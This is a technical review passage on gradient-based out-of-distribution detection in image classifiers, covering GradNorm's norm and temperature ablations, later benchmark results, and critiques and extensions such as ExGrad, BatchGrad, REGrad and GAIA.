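### The choice of norm

In an Lq norm, a larger q gives more weight to the largest entries of the gradient. The table shows the averages and the Textures results for several values of q.

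| Norm | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | FPR95 on Textures | AUROC on Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.3 | 56.54% | 83.62% | 53.21% | 82.82% |
| L0.5 | 56.55% | 83.71% | 41.54% | 88.46% |
| L0.8 | 55.80% | 84.84% | 33.40% | 92.07% |
| L1 | 54.70% | 86.31% | 61.42% | 81.07% |
| L2 | 76.83% | 79.00% | 85.20% | 70.21% |
| L∞ | 83.56% | 74.27% | 88.40% | 66.13% |

Huang and colleagues argue that L1 works best because it weights all entries equally, while higher norms give more weight to the largest ones. The algebra for the output factor supports this. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes gives all its probability to one of them. The error is 0.999 for that class and −0.001 for each of the other 999. With L1, the top class contributes half of the total. With L2, it contributes 99.9%, so the output factor is almost a measure of confidence alone. With L0.8, it contributes only about 20%, and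 the rest comes from the classes with zero probability.

The exponent has a similar effect on the features. A high exponent emphasises the few strongest features, and a low exponent makes the factor depend more on how many features are active. At the upper extreme, the score is roughly the largest feature times the maximum softmax probability. This score's average AUROC was 74.27%, compared with 79.29% for softmax confidence alone, so multiplying by the largest feature made detection worse.

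L1 had the best averages. Switching from L1 to L0.8 raised AUROC on Textures by 11 points and nearly halved FPR95, but it lowered AUROC on iNaturalist from 90.33% to 82.69%. L1 did better than every higher norm on all four OOD sets, but all three exponents below 1 did better than L1 on Textures. Huang and colleagues do not explain why Textures differs.

### Temperature

The best temperature also depended on the OOD set. Raising T from 1 to 2 lowered the average AUROC only slightly, from 86.31% to 86.13%, but the gains and losses on individual sets were larger.

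| Temperature | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80.01% | 81.47% | 76.38% | 75.29% |
| 1 | 90.33% | 89.03% | 84.82% | 81.07% |
| 2 | 87.33% | 91.67% | 87.54% | 77.98% |
| 4 | 79.68% | 89.87% | 85.97% | 70.96% |

Even T = 4 gave a higher AUROC than T = 1 on the two sets of scenes, but it lowered AUROC by about 10 points on iNaturalist and Textures. At T = 0.0625, average AUROC fell to 74.74%, the feature-factor limit described earlier.

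### The feature and output factors separately

Huang and colleagues also used the two factors of the score as separate detectors.

| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| U (features) | 71.00% | 74.65% |
| V (output) | 73.18% | 81.66% |
| U × V (GradNorm) | 54.70% | 86.31% |

Each factor alone had an FPR95 close to energy's 71.03%, so GradNorm's advantage comes from combining them. An OOD image has to produce both strong features and a concentrated prediction to get a high score, and fewer images do both than do either one.

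### Larger networks

GradNorm worked less well on the larger networks in the same family. In the table, a width of 3 means each layer has three times the standard number of channels.

| Depth | Width | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 56.91% | 84.17% |
| 101 | 1 | 55.84% | 84.63% |
| 50 | 3 | 61.74% | 81.89% |
| 152 | 2 | 61.76% | 81.33% |
| 101 | 3 | 66.20% | 78.89% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of ID and OOD images harder to tell apart. Width seems to matter more than depth. Tripling the width of the 101-layer network lowered AUROC by 5.7 points, while doubling the depth at standard width raised it slightly. The comparison includes only GradNorm, so other scores may have declined on the wider networks too.

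The 101-layer network of standard width scored 55.84% and 84.63% here, slightly worse than the 54.70% and 86.31% in the main experiment. The paper describes both networks as ResNetv2-101 models from the same family but does not explain the difference.

### Settings chosen on the test sets

Huang and colleagues describe GradNorm as free of hyperparameters, meaning settings that a user has to tune, which is true once the layer, norm and temperature are fixed. But they compared options for all three on the same four OOD sets that they used for the main result, so the reported performance may be somewhat inflated.

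The temperature is the least worrying of these choices, because T = 1 is the ordinary softmax and an obvious default. The norm matters more, because with the L2 norm, which Lee and AlRegib had used, GradNorm's average FPR95 would have been 76.83%, worse than energy's. Results on other networks and OOD sets, with the settings unchanged, are a better guide to how well the method generalises.

### OpenOOD v1.5

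In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested GradNorm on four benchmarks. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a pretrained ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC for near-OOD sets, then far-OOD sets.

| ID | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% / 90.73% | 87.58% / 91.21% | 54.90% / 57.55% |
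| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% / 77.76% | 80.91% / 79.77% | 70.13% / 69.14% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% / 90.13% | 82.50% / 90.86% | 72.75% / 84.26% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% / 85.23% | 75.89% / 89.47% | 72.96% / 90.25% |

GradNorm did better than the energy score in only one of the eight comparisons, on far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, which is the closest to the 2021 experiment. It ranked sixth there among the 19 post-hoc methods with results, and thirteenth on near-OOD images for the same network. On CIFAR-10 it was close to chance, and only one of the other 19 post-hoc methods did worse.

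On CIFAR-10, most confident predictions give only one of the ten classes a probability above 10%, and in those cases V ranks images in the same order as maximum softmax probability. Maximum softmax probability scored 90.73% on the far-OOD sets and GradNorm scored 57.55%, so the drop must come mainly from multiplying by U, the feature norm. On this network, the feature norm therefore either was a poor guide to familiarity or tended to be larger for unfamiliar images.

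In the later tests, GradNorm did better with more classes. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share the same far-OOD sets, and GradNorm's AUROC on them was 11.6 points higher with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 than with the ten of CIFAR-10, while the energy score's was 11.4 points lower. ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K also share their OOD sets. GradNorm's far-OOD AUROC was 6 points higher with ImageNet-1K, and softmax confidence's was 5 points lower, although the network also changed. The 2021 experiments did not follow this pattern. With ResNet-20, GradNorm's average AUROC was 93.12% on CIFAR-10 and 81.72% on CIFAR-100.

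### Why the lead on ImageNet shrank

On ImageNet-1K, GradNorm's AUROC was 3.6 points higher than the energy score's in the 2021 experiments, but less than one point higher on the far-OOD sets of Zhang and colleagues. In *DAVIS*, Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026) re-ran GradNorm and other detectors to compare them with a new post-hoc method based on the maximum and spread of each feature across the image. Their results suggest that most of the difference between these two margins comes from the OOD sets.

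GradNorm's 2021 advantage over energy carried over to a different network, a ResNet-50. Its AUROC was 2 to 4 points higher than energy's on each of the four OOD sets from 2021, and its FPR95 averaged 36.5% across those sets, compared with 57.7% for energy.

Hassan and colleagues also tested OpenImage-O, a set drawn from the Open Images collection. GradNorm's AUROC on it was 80.44%, compared with 87.08% for energy and 83.89% for maximum softmax probability. The far-OOD group of Zhang and colleagues contains OpenImage-O, iNaturalist and Textures, but not SUN or Places. Over those three sets, the ResNet-50 results average 88.3% for GradNorm and 88.1% for energy. This single change in the OOD sets removes almost all of GradNorm's lead in AUROC.

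GradNorm still had the lower FPR95 on OpenImage-O, 57.76% against 64.70%.

Zhang and colleagues tested near-OOD detection on SSB-hard (49,000 images from other ImageNet categories) and NINCO (5,879 hand-picked images). On these sets, the AUROCs from Hassan and colleagues average 73.0% for GradNorm and 75.9% for energy, the same as in the earlier benchmark to one decimal place. GradNorm's weakness on near-OOD ImageNet images is therefore well supported for ResNet-50.

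Newer post-hoc methods have also outperformed GradNorm. With the ResNet-50 and five far-OOD datasets that Hassan and colleagues used, GradNorm averaged an FPR95 of 40.74%. ASH and SCALE, which prune or rescale the features before computing an energy score, averaged 25.93% and 24.76%.

### Conflicting results on CIFAR-10

The near-chance result on CIFAR-10 did not reappear in 2026. The table gives the average AUROCs that Hassan and colleagues measured on six far-OOD sets.

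| Network | CIFAR-10, energy | CIFAR-10, GradNorm | CIFAR-100, energy | CIFAR-100, GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | 95.42% | 95.82% | 83.29% | 84.17% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.14% | 93.49% | 83.18% | 76.94% |
| ResNet-34 | 95.29% | 93.46% | 83.64% | 73.43% |
| Wide-ResNet-28-10 | 95.50% | 93.37% | 81.14% | 80.27% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 92.65% | 90.86% | 82.77% | 76.58% |

GradNorm had a higher AUROC than energy only on DenseNet-101. On CIFAR-100, its FPR95 was lower than energy's on all five networks, even though its AUROC was lower on four of them. As in 2021, GradNorm did less well on scene images. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, its AUROC on Places was 88.65%, compared with 92.39% for energy.

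For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Hassan and colleagues reported an average of 93.49% for GradNorm, while Zhang and colleagues reported 57.55%. The difference in OOD sets cannot explain the whole gap. Both studies used SVHN, Textures and Places. Hassan and colleagues added two versions of LSUN and one of iSUN, but even if GradNorm scored 100% on those three, it must have averaged at least 87% on the shared sets. Zhang and colleagues added only MNIST, and even if GradNorm scored 0% there, its average on the shared sets was at most 77%.

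The networks or the implementations must therefore differ in some way that matters to GradNorm. Chance variation between training runs is too small to explain the gap between the studies, because the standard deviation over the three runs of Zhang and colleagues was 3.2 points. A difference in training is a plausible cause, since GradNorm depends on the scale of the features. The energy score changed much less between the studies, averaging 91.21% in one and 94.14% in the other.

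The choice of OOD sets affects GradNorm's average AUROC. Zhang and colleagues left out the resized version of LSUN because its images contain obvious artefacts that make detection trivial. GradNorm's AUROC on that set was 98.94% with the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, so including it raises the average.

### Newer architectures

Hassan and colleagues tested six networks trained on ImageNet-1k. Three are older convolutional designs, and the others are EfficientNet-B0, ConvNeXt-B and the image transformer Swin-B. The table gives averages over the four OOD sets from 2021 and OpenImage-O.

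| Network | FPR95, energy | FPR95, GradNorm | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, energy | AUROC, GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 59.14% | 40.74% | 82.98% | 86.99% | 88.23% |
| DenseNet-121 | 53.00% | 44.86% | 82.72% | 87.50% | 86.34% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 61.56% | 44.78% | 80.70% | 86.27% | 88.77% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 80.50% | 90.60% | 82.48% | 75.60% | 54.81% |
| Swin-B | 78.48% | 75.72% | 81.84% | 62.45% | 82.24% |
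| ConvNeXt-B | 50.31% | 94.83% | 74.25% | 87.33% | 39.55% |

GradNorm reduced FPR95 on all three older networks. On EfficientNet-B0 it was only slightly better than chance, and on ConvNeXt-B it usually ranked OOD images as more familiar than ID images. Its AUROC on Textures with ConvNeXt-B was 19.87%.

Other detectors also performed poorly on the newer networks. SCALE, one of the best methods on ResNet-50, had an AUROC of 28.54% on Swin-B. Hassan and colleagues attribute such failures partly to layer normalisation, which Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B use, and to activation functions other than ReLU. For EfficientNet-B0, they cite only variations in its design.

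Layer normalisation could affect GradNorm because it shifts and rescales a list of activations to have mean 0 and variance 1, then applies learned adjustments. If it acts directly on the feature vector, it removes the overall strength that U is supposed to measure. Suppose an ID image activates one of four features strongly and an OOD image activates two of them equally. Without the learned adjustments, layer normalisation gives (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) for the first and (1, 1, −1, −1) for the second. The inactive features become negative, so their absolute values also count towards U. The absolute values sum to 3.46 for the ID image and 4 for the OOD image, so the OOD image has the larger U, however strong the original activations were.

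On ConvNeXt-B, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 74.25%, so it tended to be higher for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. A feature factor that tended to be larger for unfamiliar inputs would explain how GradNorm's AUROC fell below 50%. However, layer normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Swin-B also uses it, and there GradNorm had a slightly higher AUROC than softmax confidence.

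Near-OOD detection on ConvNeXt-B failed in the same way, with an AUROC of 40.16%. The paper reports an even lower AUROC of 29.45% for Swin-B, but this figure is less reliable because the Swin-B results list identical values for softmax confidence and energy on every near-OOD set, which suggests a copying error.

### Differences in what the network has learned

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for properties of a trained network that predict which detectors suit it. They varied the architecture (the convolutional network VGG-13 or a vision transformer), the training data and the training procedure, using three procedures that changed the loss or added an output for the network's confidence. They ranked detectors by AURC and AUGRC, two measures used in research on detecting classifier failures, so their results are not directly comparable with the AUROCs above.

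They measured a property called neural collapse. In a fully collapsed network, the last-layer features of all training images in a class are nearly identical, the class averages are equally far apart, and the last-layer weights for each class point towards that class's average. The detectors tended to rank in a similar order on networks with similar collapse measurements, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.70 depending on the training procedure.

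Gradient-based scores were more competitive when collapse was weak, while scores that measure the distance to a class average or to the boundary between classes did better when it was strong. Across the convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes were best for near-OOD images. On the transformers, most of the leading methods measured how well a few main directions in feature space could reconstruct an image's features.

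Differences in collapse could explain why two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave such different GradNorm results, but confirming this would require measuring collapse in both. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also used the collapse measurements to choose detectors in advance. A model fitted to the VGG-13 results produced a shortlist of detectors for each new ResNet-18 without any OOD data. The shortlists reduced the average gap to the best available detector by 55% to 80%, compared with using the strongest single detector everywhere. These figures use the best detector on each shortlist, so a user would still have to choose among those listed.

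## 2022: the argument that the gradient is not needed

GradNorm's last-layer score is a feature norm multiplied by a function of the predicted probabilities, and a forward pass gives both. Igoe and colleagues argued in 2022 that this combination, and not any special property of gradients, explains why the method works. If so, there is no reason to keep the two factors that differentiation happens to produce, and other products might detect OOD inputs better with less computation.

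### ExGrad

To see whether GradNorm's loss was essential, Igoe and colleagues built a different gradient score. ExGrad is the average size of the gradient when the labels come from the model's own predictions:

S(x) = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖₁.

GradNorm instead averages the gradients first, with equal weights, and then takes the norm.

In the last layer, the absolute errors for label y sum to 2(1 − p_y), as before, so the gradient for that label has an L1 norm of 2(1 − p_y)‖h‖₁. Averaging over the labels gives

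S(x) = 2 ‖h‖₁ Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

The term pₖ(1 − pₖ) is the variance of a yes/no variable that is "yes" with probability pₖ, so Igoe and colleagues describe the output factor as a sum of variances. This sum equals 1 − Σₖ pₖ², the probability that two labels drawn independently from the predictions differ. It is 0 for a certain prediction and 1 − 1/C for a uniform one, so a large ExGrad score is a sign of an OOD input.

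If OOD inputs have flatter predictions and weaker features than ID inputs, ExGrad's output factor rises on them while its feature factor falls. Igoe and colleagues note these opposite trends. The two factors can therefore cancel, a conflict that GradNorm does not have. The table applies ExGrad to the four images from the worked example.

| Image | Feature norm | Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
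| ID | 3 | 0.185 | 1.11 |
| OOD, uncertain | 2 | 0.655 | 2.62 |
| OOD, confident, weak features | 1 | 0.185 | 0.37 |
| OOD, confident, strong features | 4 | 0.185 | 1.48 |

ExGrad ranks the confident OOD image with strong features as less familiar than the ID image, which GradNorm could not do. But it ranks the confident OOD image with weak features as the most familiar. It would also miss the uncertain image if that image's features summed to 0.8 instead of 2, because the score would drop to 1.05.

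ExGrad's output factor also levels off when predictions are very uncertain, whereas GradNorm's levels off when they are confident. If a network with 1,000 classes splits its probability equally among m of them, ExGrad's factor is 1 − 1/m. It rises from 0 to 0.5 as m goes from 1 to 2, but only from 0.99 to 0.999 as m goes from 100 to 1,000. The ranking of very uncertain images therefore depends almost entirely on the feature norm, which puts them in the wrong order if OOD images have weaker features.

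### Small networks: the predictions alone do better

Igoe and colleagues took pretrained classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN from an open-source library and tested each against the other two datasets, using 10,000 test images from each dataset. The table gives AUROCs for last-layer scores. The feature-norm column is a score that averages the L1 gradient norms equally over all labels. By the GradNorm derivation, this average depends only on ‖h‖₁.

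| ID | OOD | Maximum softmax probability | GradNorm's output factor | Feature norm | GradNorm | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 97.4% | 85.7% | 89.6% | 96.3% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 98.7% | 99.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.4% | 92.8% | 88.6% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 94.3% | 94.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| SVHN | MNIST | 81.3% | 81.1% | 60.6% | 73.5% | 84.0% |
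| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 95.5% | 95.5% | 81.7% | 92.6% | 93.1% |
| Average | | 93.2% | 93.5% | 85.0% | 90.6% | 92.5% |

GradNorm's output factor alone did better than the full GradNorm score on five of the six pairs. ExGrad's output factor alone averaged 93.3%, also higher than the full ExGrad score. Igoe and colleagues tested seven kinds of gradient score, each on both the last layer and the whole network, and none had a higher average than maximum softmax probability, the simplest baseline.

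CIFAR-10 against SVHN is the exception for GradNorm. The feature norm alone separated the two datasets almost perfectly, and multiplying by it raised GradNorm's AUROC from 94.8% to 99.5%. It lowered ExGrad's AUROC from 94.4% to 91.9%, as expected from the cancellation argument.

The averages come from only three networks, and the two datasets in each pair look very different. GradNorm's standard deviation across the pairs was 9.2 points, about three times its average gap to the output factor. The results show that the gradient scores were unnecessary on those networks, but are weak evidence for a general ranking. The later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that the gradient is unnecessary for CIFAR-10, where softmax confidence did far better than GradNorm.

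One of the paper's seven scores is the norm of the average gradient under the model's own predictions. That average is always exactly zero, as the first section noted, and this holds in every layer. Yet the paper reports average AUROCs of 72.5% for all layers and 74.1% for the last layer. These values can only come from rounding errors or some approximation in the calculation.

### ImageNet: feature norm times energy

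The feature norm was useful on ImageNet. Igoe and colleagues used the same ResNetv2-101 and four OOD sets as Huang and colleagues, and combined ‖h‖₁ with several functions of the output. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Output factor | Alone | Multiplied by ‖h‖₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 79.2% | 82.1% |
| Energy (sign reversed) | 82.7% | 87.9% |
| Distance from uniform | 81.6% | 86.4% (GradNorm) |
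| Σ pₖ² (one minus ExGrad's factor) | 79.9% | 74.8% |

The product with energy had a higher AUROC than GradNorm on all four OOD sets, by 0.6 points on Textures and 1.3 to 2.3 points on the others. This product can be defined without a loss function, so it is the paper's best evidence that the combination matters more than the gradient.

ExGrad averaged 69.4%, about 10 points below its output factor alone. A likely reason is that weaker features on OOD images, which Huang and colleagues had found with this network, partly cancelled the output factor's signal.

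Replacing ExGrad's factor with one minus its value makes both factors fall on OOD images, which should remove the conflict. This raised the result to 74.8%, still below the 79.9% for the output factor alone. Igoe and colleagues could not explain this and suspected the large number of classes. The result is more surprising because the new factor, Σ pₖ², always lies between the square of the maximum softmax probability and that probability itself, so its product with ‖h‖₁ should perform much like the product that scored 82.1%. Instead, it performed like the feature norm alone, for which Huang and colleagues had reported 74.65%.

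Igoe and colleagues then tried twelve feature norms with each of the four output factors. The best combination was the L0.3 norm times energy, at 91.7%, compared with 90.1% for MOS, which is not a post-hoc method. But they chose the norm using the test sets and acknowledge that the comparison "is not exactly fair". The 0.3 exponent may not transfer to other scores. *GradOrth* (2023), which projects gradients before measuring them, found an exponent of 0.3 no better than the L2 norm.

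Multiplying by energy also makes the ranking of images depend on the absolute level of the logits. Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged and shifts all energies equally, so the rankings by GradNorm and by energy stay the same, but the ranking by the product can change. Suppose two images have feature norms of 3 and 2 and sign-reversed energies of 4 and 7, which gives products of 12 and 14. Adding 10 to every logit changes the products to 42 and 34, which reverses the order.

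Later methods also relied on features without computing a gradient. *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) computes a scaling factor from each input's last-layer features, multiplies the logits by it and then calculates the energy score, all without training data. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) ignores the network's outputs and scores an input by the norm of the feature map from a single block. It chooses the block without real OOD data, by creating artificial OOD images from training images and finding the block with the largest ratio of training-image norm to artificial-image norm.

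Scores built on the feature norm still depend on the norm being a reliable sign of unfamiliar input. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) finds that some models violate the assumptions behind feature-norm detectors and suggests that such detectors may need special training. GradNorm's failure on ConvNeXt-B may have the same cause, and removing the backward pass would not fix it.

### The feature-extraction hypothesis and BatchGrad

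Igoe and colleagues also challenged Lee and AlRegib's argument that an input must be novel if it requires a large change to the network. They called this argument the feature-extraction hypothesis because it assumes that most of a deep network extracts features, and that these features should already work well on familiar data.

They object that a gradient at a single input does not measure how hard it is to learn useful features. GradNorm's gradient is a step towards fitting a dataset that contains one image with uniformly random labels. The network can fit that dataset by changing its output for this image, regardless of the effect on other images. For example, setting all the last layer's weights and biases to zero would fit the dataset perfectly but make the classifier useless.

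BatchGrad was their attempt at a fairer test of the hypothesis. It adds one training image from each class, with its correct label, to the loss. A network that fits this larger set has to accommodate the test image while still classifying the others. The score is

S(x) = Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ (log pₖ(x) + Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ))‖₁,

where xᵢ is the training image from class i and yᵢ is its label. If gradients detect OOD inputs by revealing missing features, the version that uses all layers should do better than the version that uses only the last layer. The opposite happened. The average AUROC was 78.7% for all layers and 92.5% for the last layer.

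The individual results make this evidence less convincing.

| ID | OOD | ExGrad, last layer | BatchGrad, last layer | ExGrad, all layers | BatchGrad, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | MNIST | 84.0% | 85.1% | 83.0% | 84.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| MNIST | SVHN | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.7% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 96.5% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.1% | 50.5% |
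| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.1% | 92.1% | 91.8% | 50.2% |

The whole gap comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-layer version was at chance. On the other two networks, the averages were 92.9% for all layers and 92.8% for the last layer. ExGrad did not fall to chance on CIFAR-10, so the cause must be the added training images, not the use of earlier layers as such. The training images' gradients may have been large enough in the earlier layers to outweigh the test image's gradient.

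In the last layer, adding the training images changed almost nothing. A well-trained network already predicts their labels with high confidence, so their gradients in that layer should be close to zero and BatchGrad should reduce to ExGrad. The loss may therefore not have imposed the intended constraint.

A more basic problem is that adding training images to the loss still does not measure how hard it would be to learn the whole set. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the training images add one more vector to the test image's gradient. All of these gradients are taken at the current weights, before any fitting.

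Comparisons between the simpler scores are better evidence against the hypothesis. Using all layers instead of only the last lowered GradNorm's average from 90.6% to 89.2% and raised ExGrad's from 92.5% to 92.6%. If earlier layers held the main signal, including them should have helped more. But these scores, like the whole-network norm that Huang and colleagues tested, do not rescale each layer, so they could still miss a useful signal.

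### What the factorisation proves

The claim of Igoe and colleagues can be proved for the last layer. The gradient there is the outer product of h and p − t, where t is the target. If the target is fixed or depends only on the predictions, two inputs with the same h and p have the same gradient, including its direction, so no score computed from that gradient can distinguish them.

This does not extend to earlier layers. Suppose a network computes a feature as h = ReLU(a₁ + 3a₂) from two activations in the layer before. An input with activations (3, 0) and another with (0, 1) both give h = 3. If their other features also match, their predictions and last-layer gradients are identical. But the derivatives for the two weights that produce h are δa₁ and δa₂, where δ is the error that backpropagation passes to h, so their absolute values sum to 3|δ| for the first input and |δ| for the second.

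A forward pass also gives a₁ and a₂, so the example doesn't prove that backpropagation is necessary. For any fully connected layer, the L1 norm of the weight gradient is the L1 norm of the layer's input times the L1 norm of the error reaching its output. The forward pass gives the input, but the error depends on the later weights and on which ReLU units are active, and computing it normally takes a backward pass. Finding out whether the error helps detection takes experiments.

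Igoe and colleagues wrote that gradients might contain useful information, but that earlier methods had used nothing that was unavailable by easier means. Some later papers describe their argument more broadly. Dauncey and colleagues summarise it as saying that layer representations can recover most of the information, although Igoe and colleagues' experiments used only the features entering the last layer. Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *STOOD-X Methodology*, cite the finding as showing that success depends on the magnitude of the learned features. This description omits the predictions, even though GradNorm's output factor had a higher average AUROC than the feature norm in both the small and the ImageNet experiments.

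*A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) addressed the question of what is special about gradients with a common decomposition, which expresses most gradient-based detectors, and some that do not explicitly use gradients, as projections of the same underlying quantities. This makes the distinction between the two families less clear, but it does not show which one detects better.

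### A theoretical defence of gradient scores

In *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, Wang and Ji (2024) defended gradients as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a model's lack of knowledge rather than from noise in the labels. They proved that the gradient of the log-probability approaches zero at a familiar input if the network is flexible enough and has unlimited training data near that input.

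The proof assumes that all the nearby examples have the same label. A network that fits them perfectly becomes certain of that label, so its prediction error vanishes and the last-layer gradient vanishes with it. The predictions alone would show this certainty. The theorem also covers only familiar inputs, and the claim that unfamiliar ones have larger gradients remains an intuition.

They also connected ExGrad to methods that add small random changes to a network's weights and measure how much the predictions move. In their result, ExGrad gives an upper bound on the average KL divergence between the predictions before and after the change. The bound is loose for small changes, because the first-order term in the divergence is exactly zero. A second-order expansion gives a closer relationship. If the changes are independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², the average divergence is approximately

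(σ²/2) Σₖ pₖ ‖∇ log pₖ‖₂²,

which is ExGrad with a squared L2 norm, up to a constant. For the last layer's weights, it becomes (σ²/2) ‖h‖₂² Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ). The theory therefore gives ExGrad's output factor a meaning, but in the last layer it leads back to a function of features and predictions.

### Tests of the defence

Wang and Ji's own score, REGrad, modifies ExGrad by weighting the squared L2 norm for each label by √pₖ instead of pₖ, giving later layers more weight, and averaging gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. The experiments used small convolutional networks for MNIST and SVHN, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-152 for CIFAR-100. The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs. The output factor is GradNorm's, although the paper labels it as ExGrad's.

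| ID | OOD | Output factor | ExGrad | GradNorm, as reported | GradNorm, sign reversed | REGrad, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot | 97.7% | 97.6% | 16.5% | 83.5% | 98.2% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% | 22.7% | 77.3% | 98.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.0% | 88.9% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 92.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 90.0% | 88.2% | 10.6% | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 89.7% | 88.6% | 24.5% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
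| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 88.3% | 25.6% | 74.4% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 50.4% | 80.0% | 10.7% | 89.3% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 41.7% | 76.9% | 27.5% | 72.5% | 79.1% |

On the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks, ExGrad performed about as well as the output factor or slightly worse, much as Igoe and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-100, ExGrad did far better than the output factor, which was no better than chance, so the predictions alone were not enough there. Igoe and colleagues had already found the same on ImageNet and remedied it by multiplying the output factor by the feature norm. Wang and Ji did not test that product, so their results do not show that the gradient was necessary.

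GradNorm's AUROCs are very low because Wang and Ji treat a large norm as a sign of uncertainty, the reverse of the original rule. Reversing the sign raises the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against SVHN from 10.7% to 89.3%, slightly better than the full REGrad method. Most of the large average improvement over GradNorm that the paper reports therefore comes from the sign.

A test of different layers bears more directly on the dispute. With SVHN as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, REGrad without altered copies of the input had an AUROC of 90.2% with all layers weighted equally, 90.7% with later layers moderately favoured, and 88.2% with only the last layer. Earlier layers thus added about two points. However, the last-layer version still combines a feature norm with an output factor that rises with uncertainty, so it has the same cancellation problem as ExGrad and is not the best possible use of h and p. GradNorm's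 output factor alone reached 89.7% on this pair, half a point below REGrad with equal weights.

The remaining argument for using earlier layers comes from methods that keep more of the gradient than its size. In *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) found that compressed gradients from the whole network often did better than last-layer features as inputs to the same detectors.

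## 2023 to 2025: from the size of the gradient to its pattern and direction

GradNorm reduces thousands of derivatives to a single number. Four methods from 2023 to 2025 keep more of the information in the gradient. GAIA measures how the gradient's entries vary, including how many are zero. GradOrth, the low-dimensional gradient method and GROOD use the gradient's direction.

### What a norm discards

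Suppose a gradient has two entries and ID inputs usually produce gradients close to (4, 3), while an OOD input produces (−3, 4). Both vectors have an L1 norm of 7 and an L2 norm of 5, so neither norm can separate them, although they are perpendicular. The component along the usual ID direction, the unit vector (0.8, 0.6), is 5 for the ID gradient and 0 for the OOD gradient.

A norm also does not show how the total is divided among the entries. The gradient (7, 0) has an L1 norm of 7 as well, but half of its entries are zero.

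Keeping the gradient's direction does not by itself answer the criticism by Igoe and colleagues, because the features and predictions already determine that direction in the last layer.

### How GAIA works

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) builds on attribution methods, which identify the parts of an image that led a classifier to its answer. These methods use the derivative of a class's logit with respect to the network's internal activations. In a convolutional network, the activations form feature maps, or channels, each a grid showing where one learned pattern appears in the image.

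Chen and colleagues built two detectors, each based on a difference they saw between CIFAR-10 and SVHN images on a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10. The SVHN images produced far fewer zero derivatives, and their average derivative per channel was noisier, with more extreme values.

GAIA-Z, the version that counts zeros, has three steps:

1. It backpropagates the predicted class's logit to the feature maps of selected layers.
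2. For each channel, it records the share of derivatives that are not zero.
3. It squares these shares, adds them up and takes the square root. A high score is a sign of an OOD input.

For example, suppose there are two channels with four units each. If an ID image has one nonzero derivative in the first channel and two in the second, the shares are 0.25 and 0.5 and the score is 0.56. An OOD image with four and three nonzero derivatives scores 1.25.

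GAIA-A combines two averages. The inner average measures how the last feature map changes with a channel in an earlier layer. The output average comes from the derivative of Σₖ log pₖ with respect to the last feature map. GAIA-A divides the absolute inner average by the square root of the absolute output average, then combines the channels as GAIA-Z does.

The output part uses the same class errors as GradNorm, multiplied by −C, but passes them back to the feature map instead of to the weights. The output average is in the denominator, so a small value makes the image look less familiar, as in GradNorm. A large inner average also makes it look less familiar, so GAIA-A uses opposite rules for the two gradients.

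### Where the zeros come from

Chen and colleagues justify GAIA-Z with the principle from attribution research that a feature with no effect on the output should have no importance. They prove that a unit gets zero importance if its derivative stays zero throughout the analysis. They argue that the network's uncertainty on an unfamiliar image gives many units some importance. This second claim rests on the observed gradients, not on the proof.

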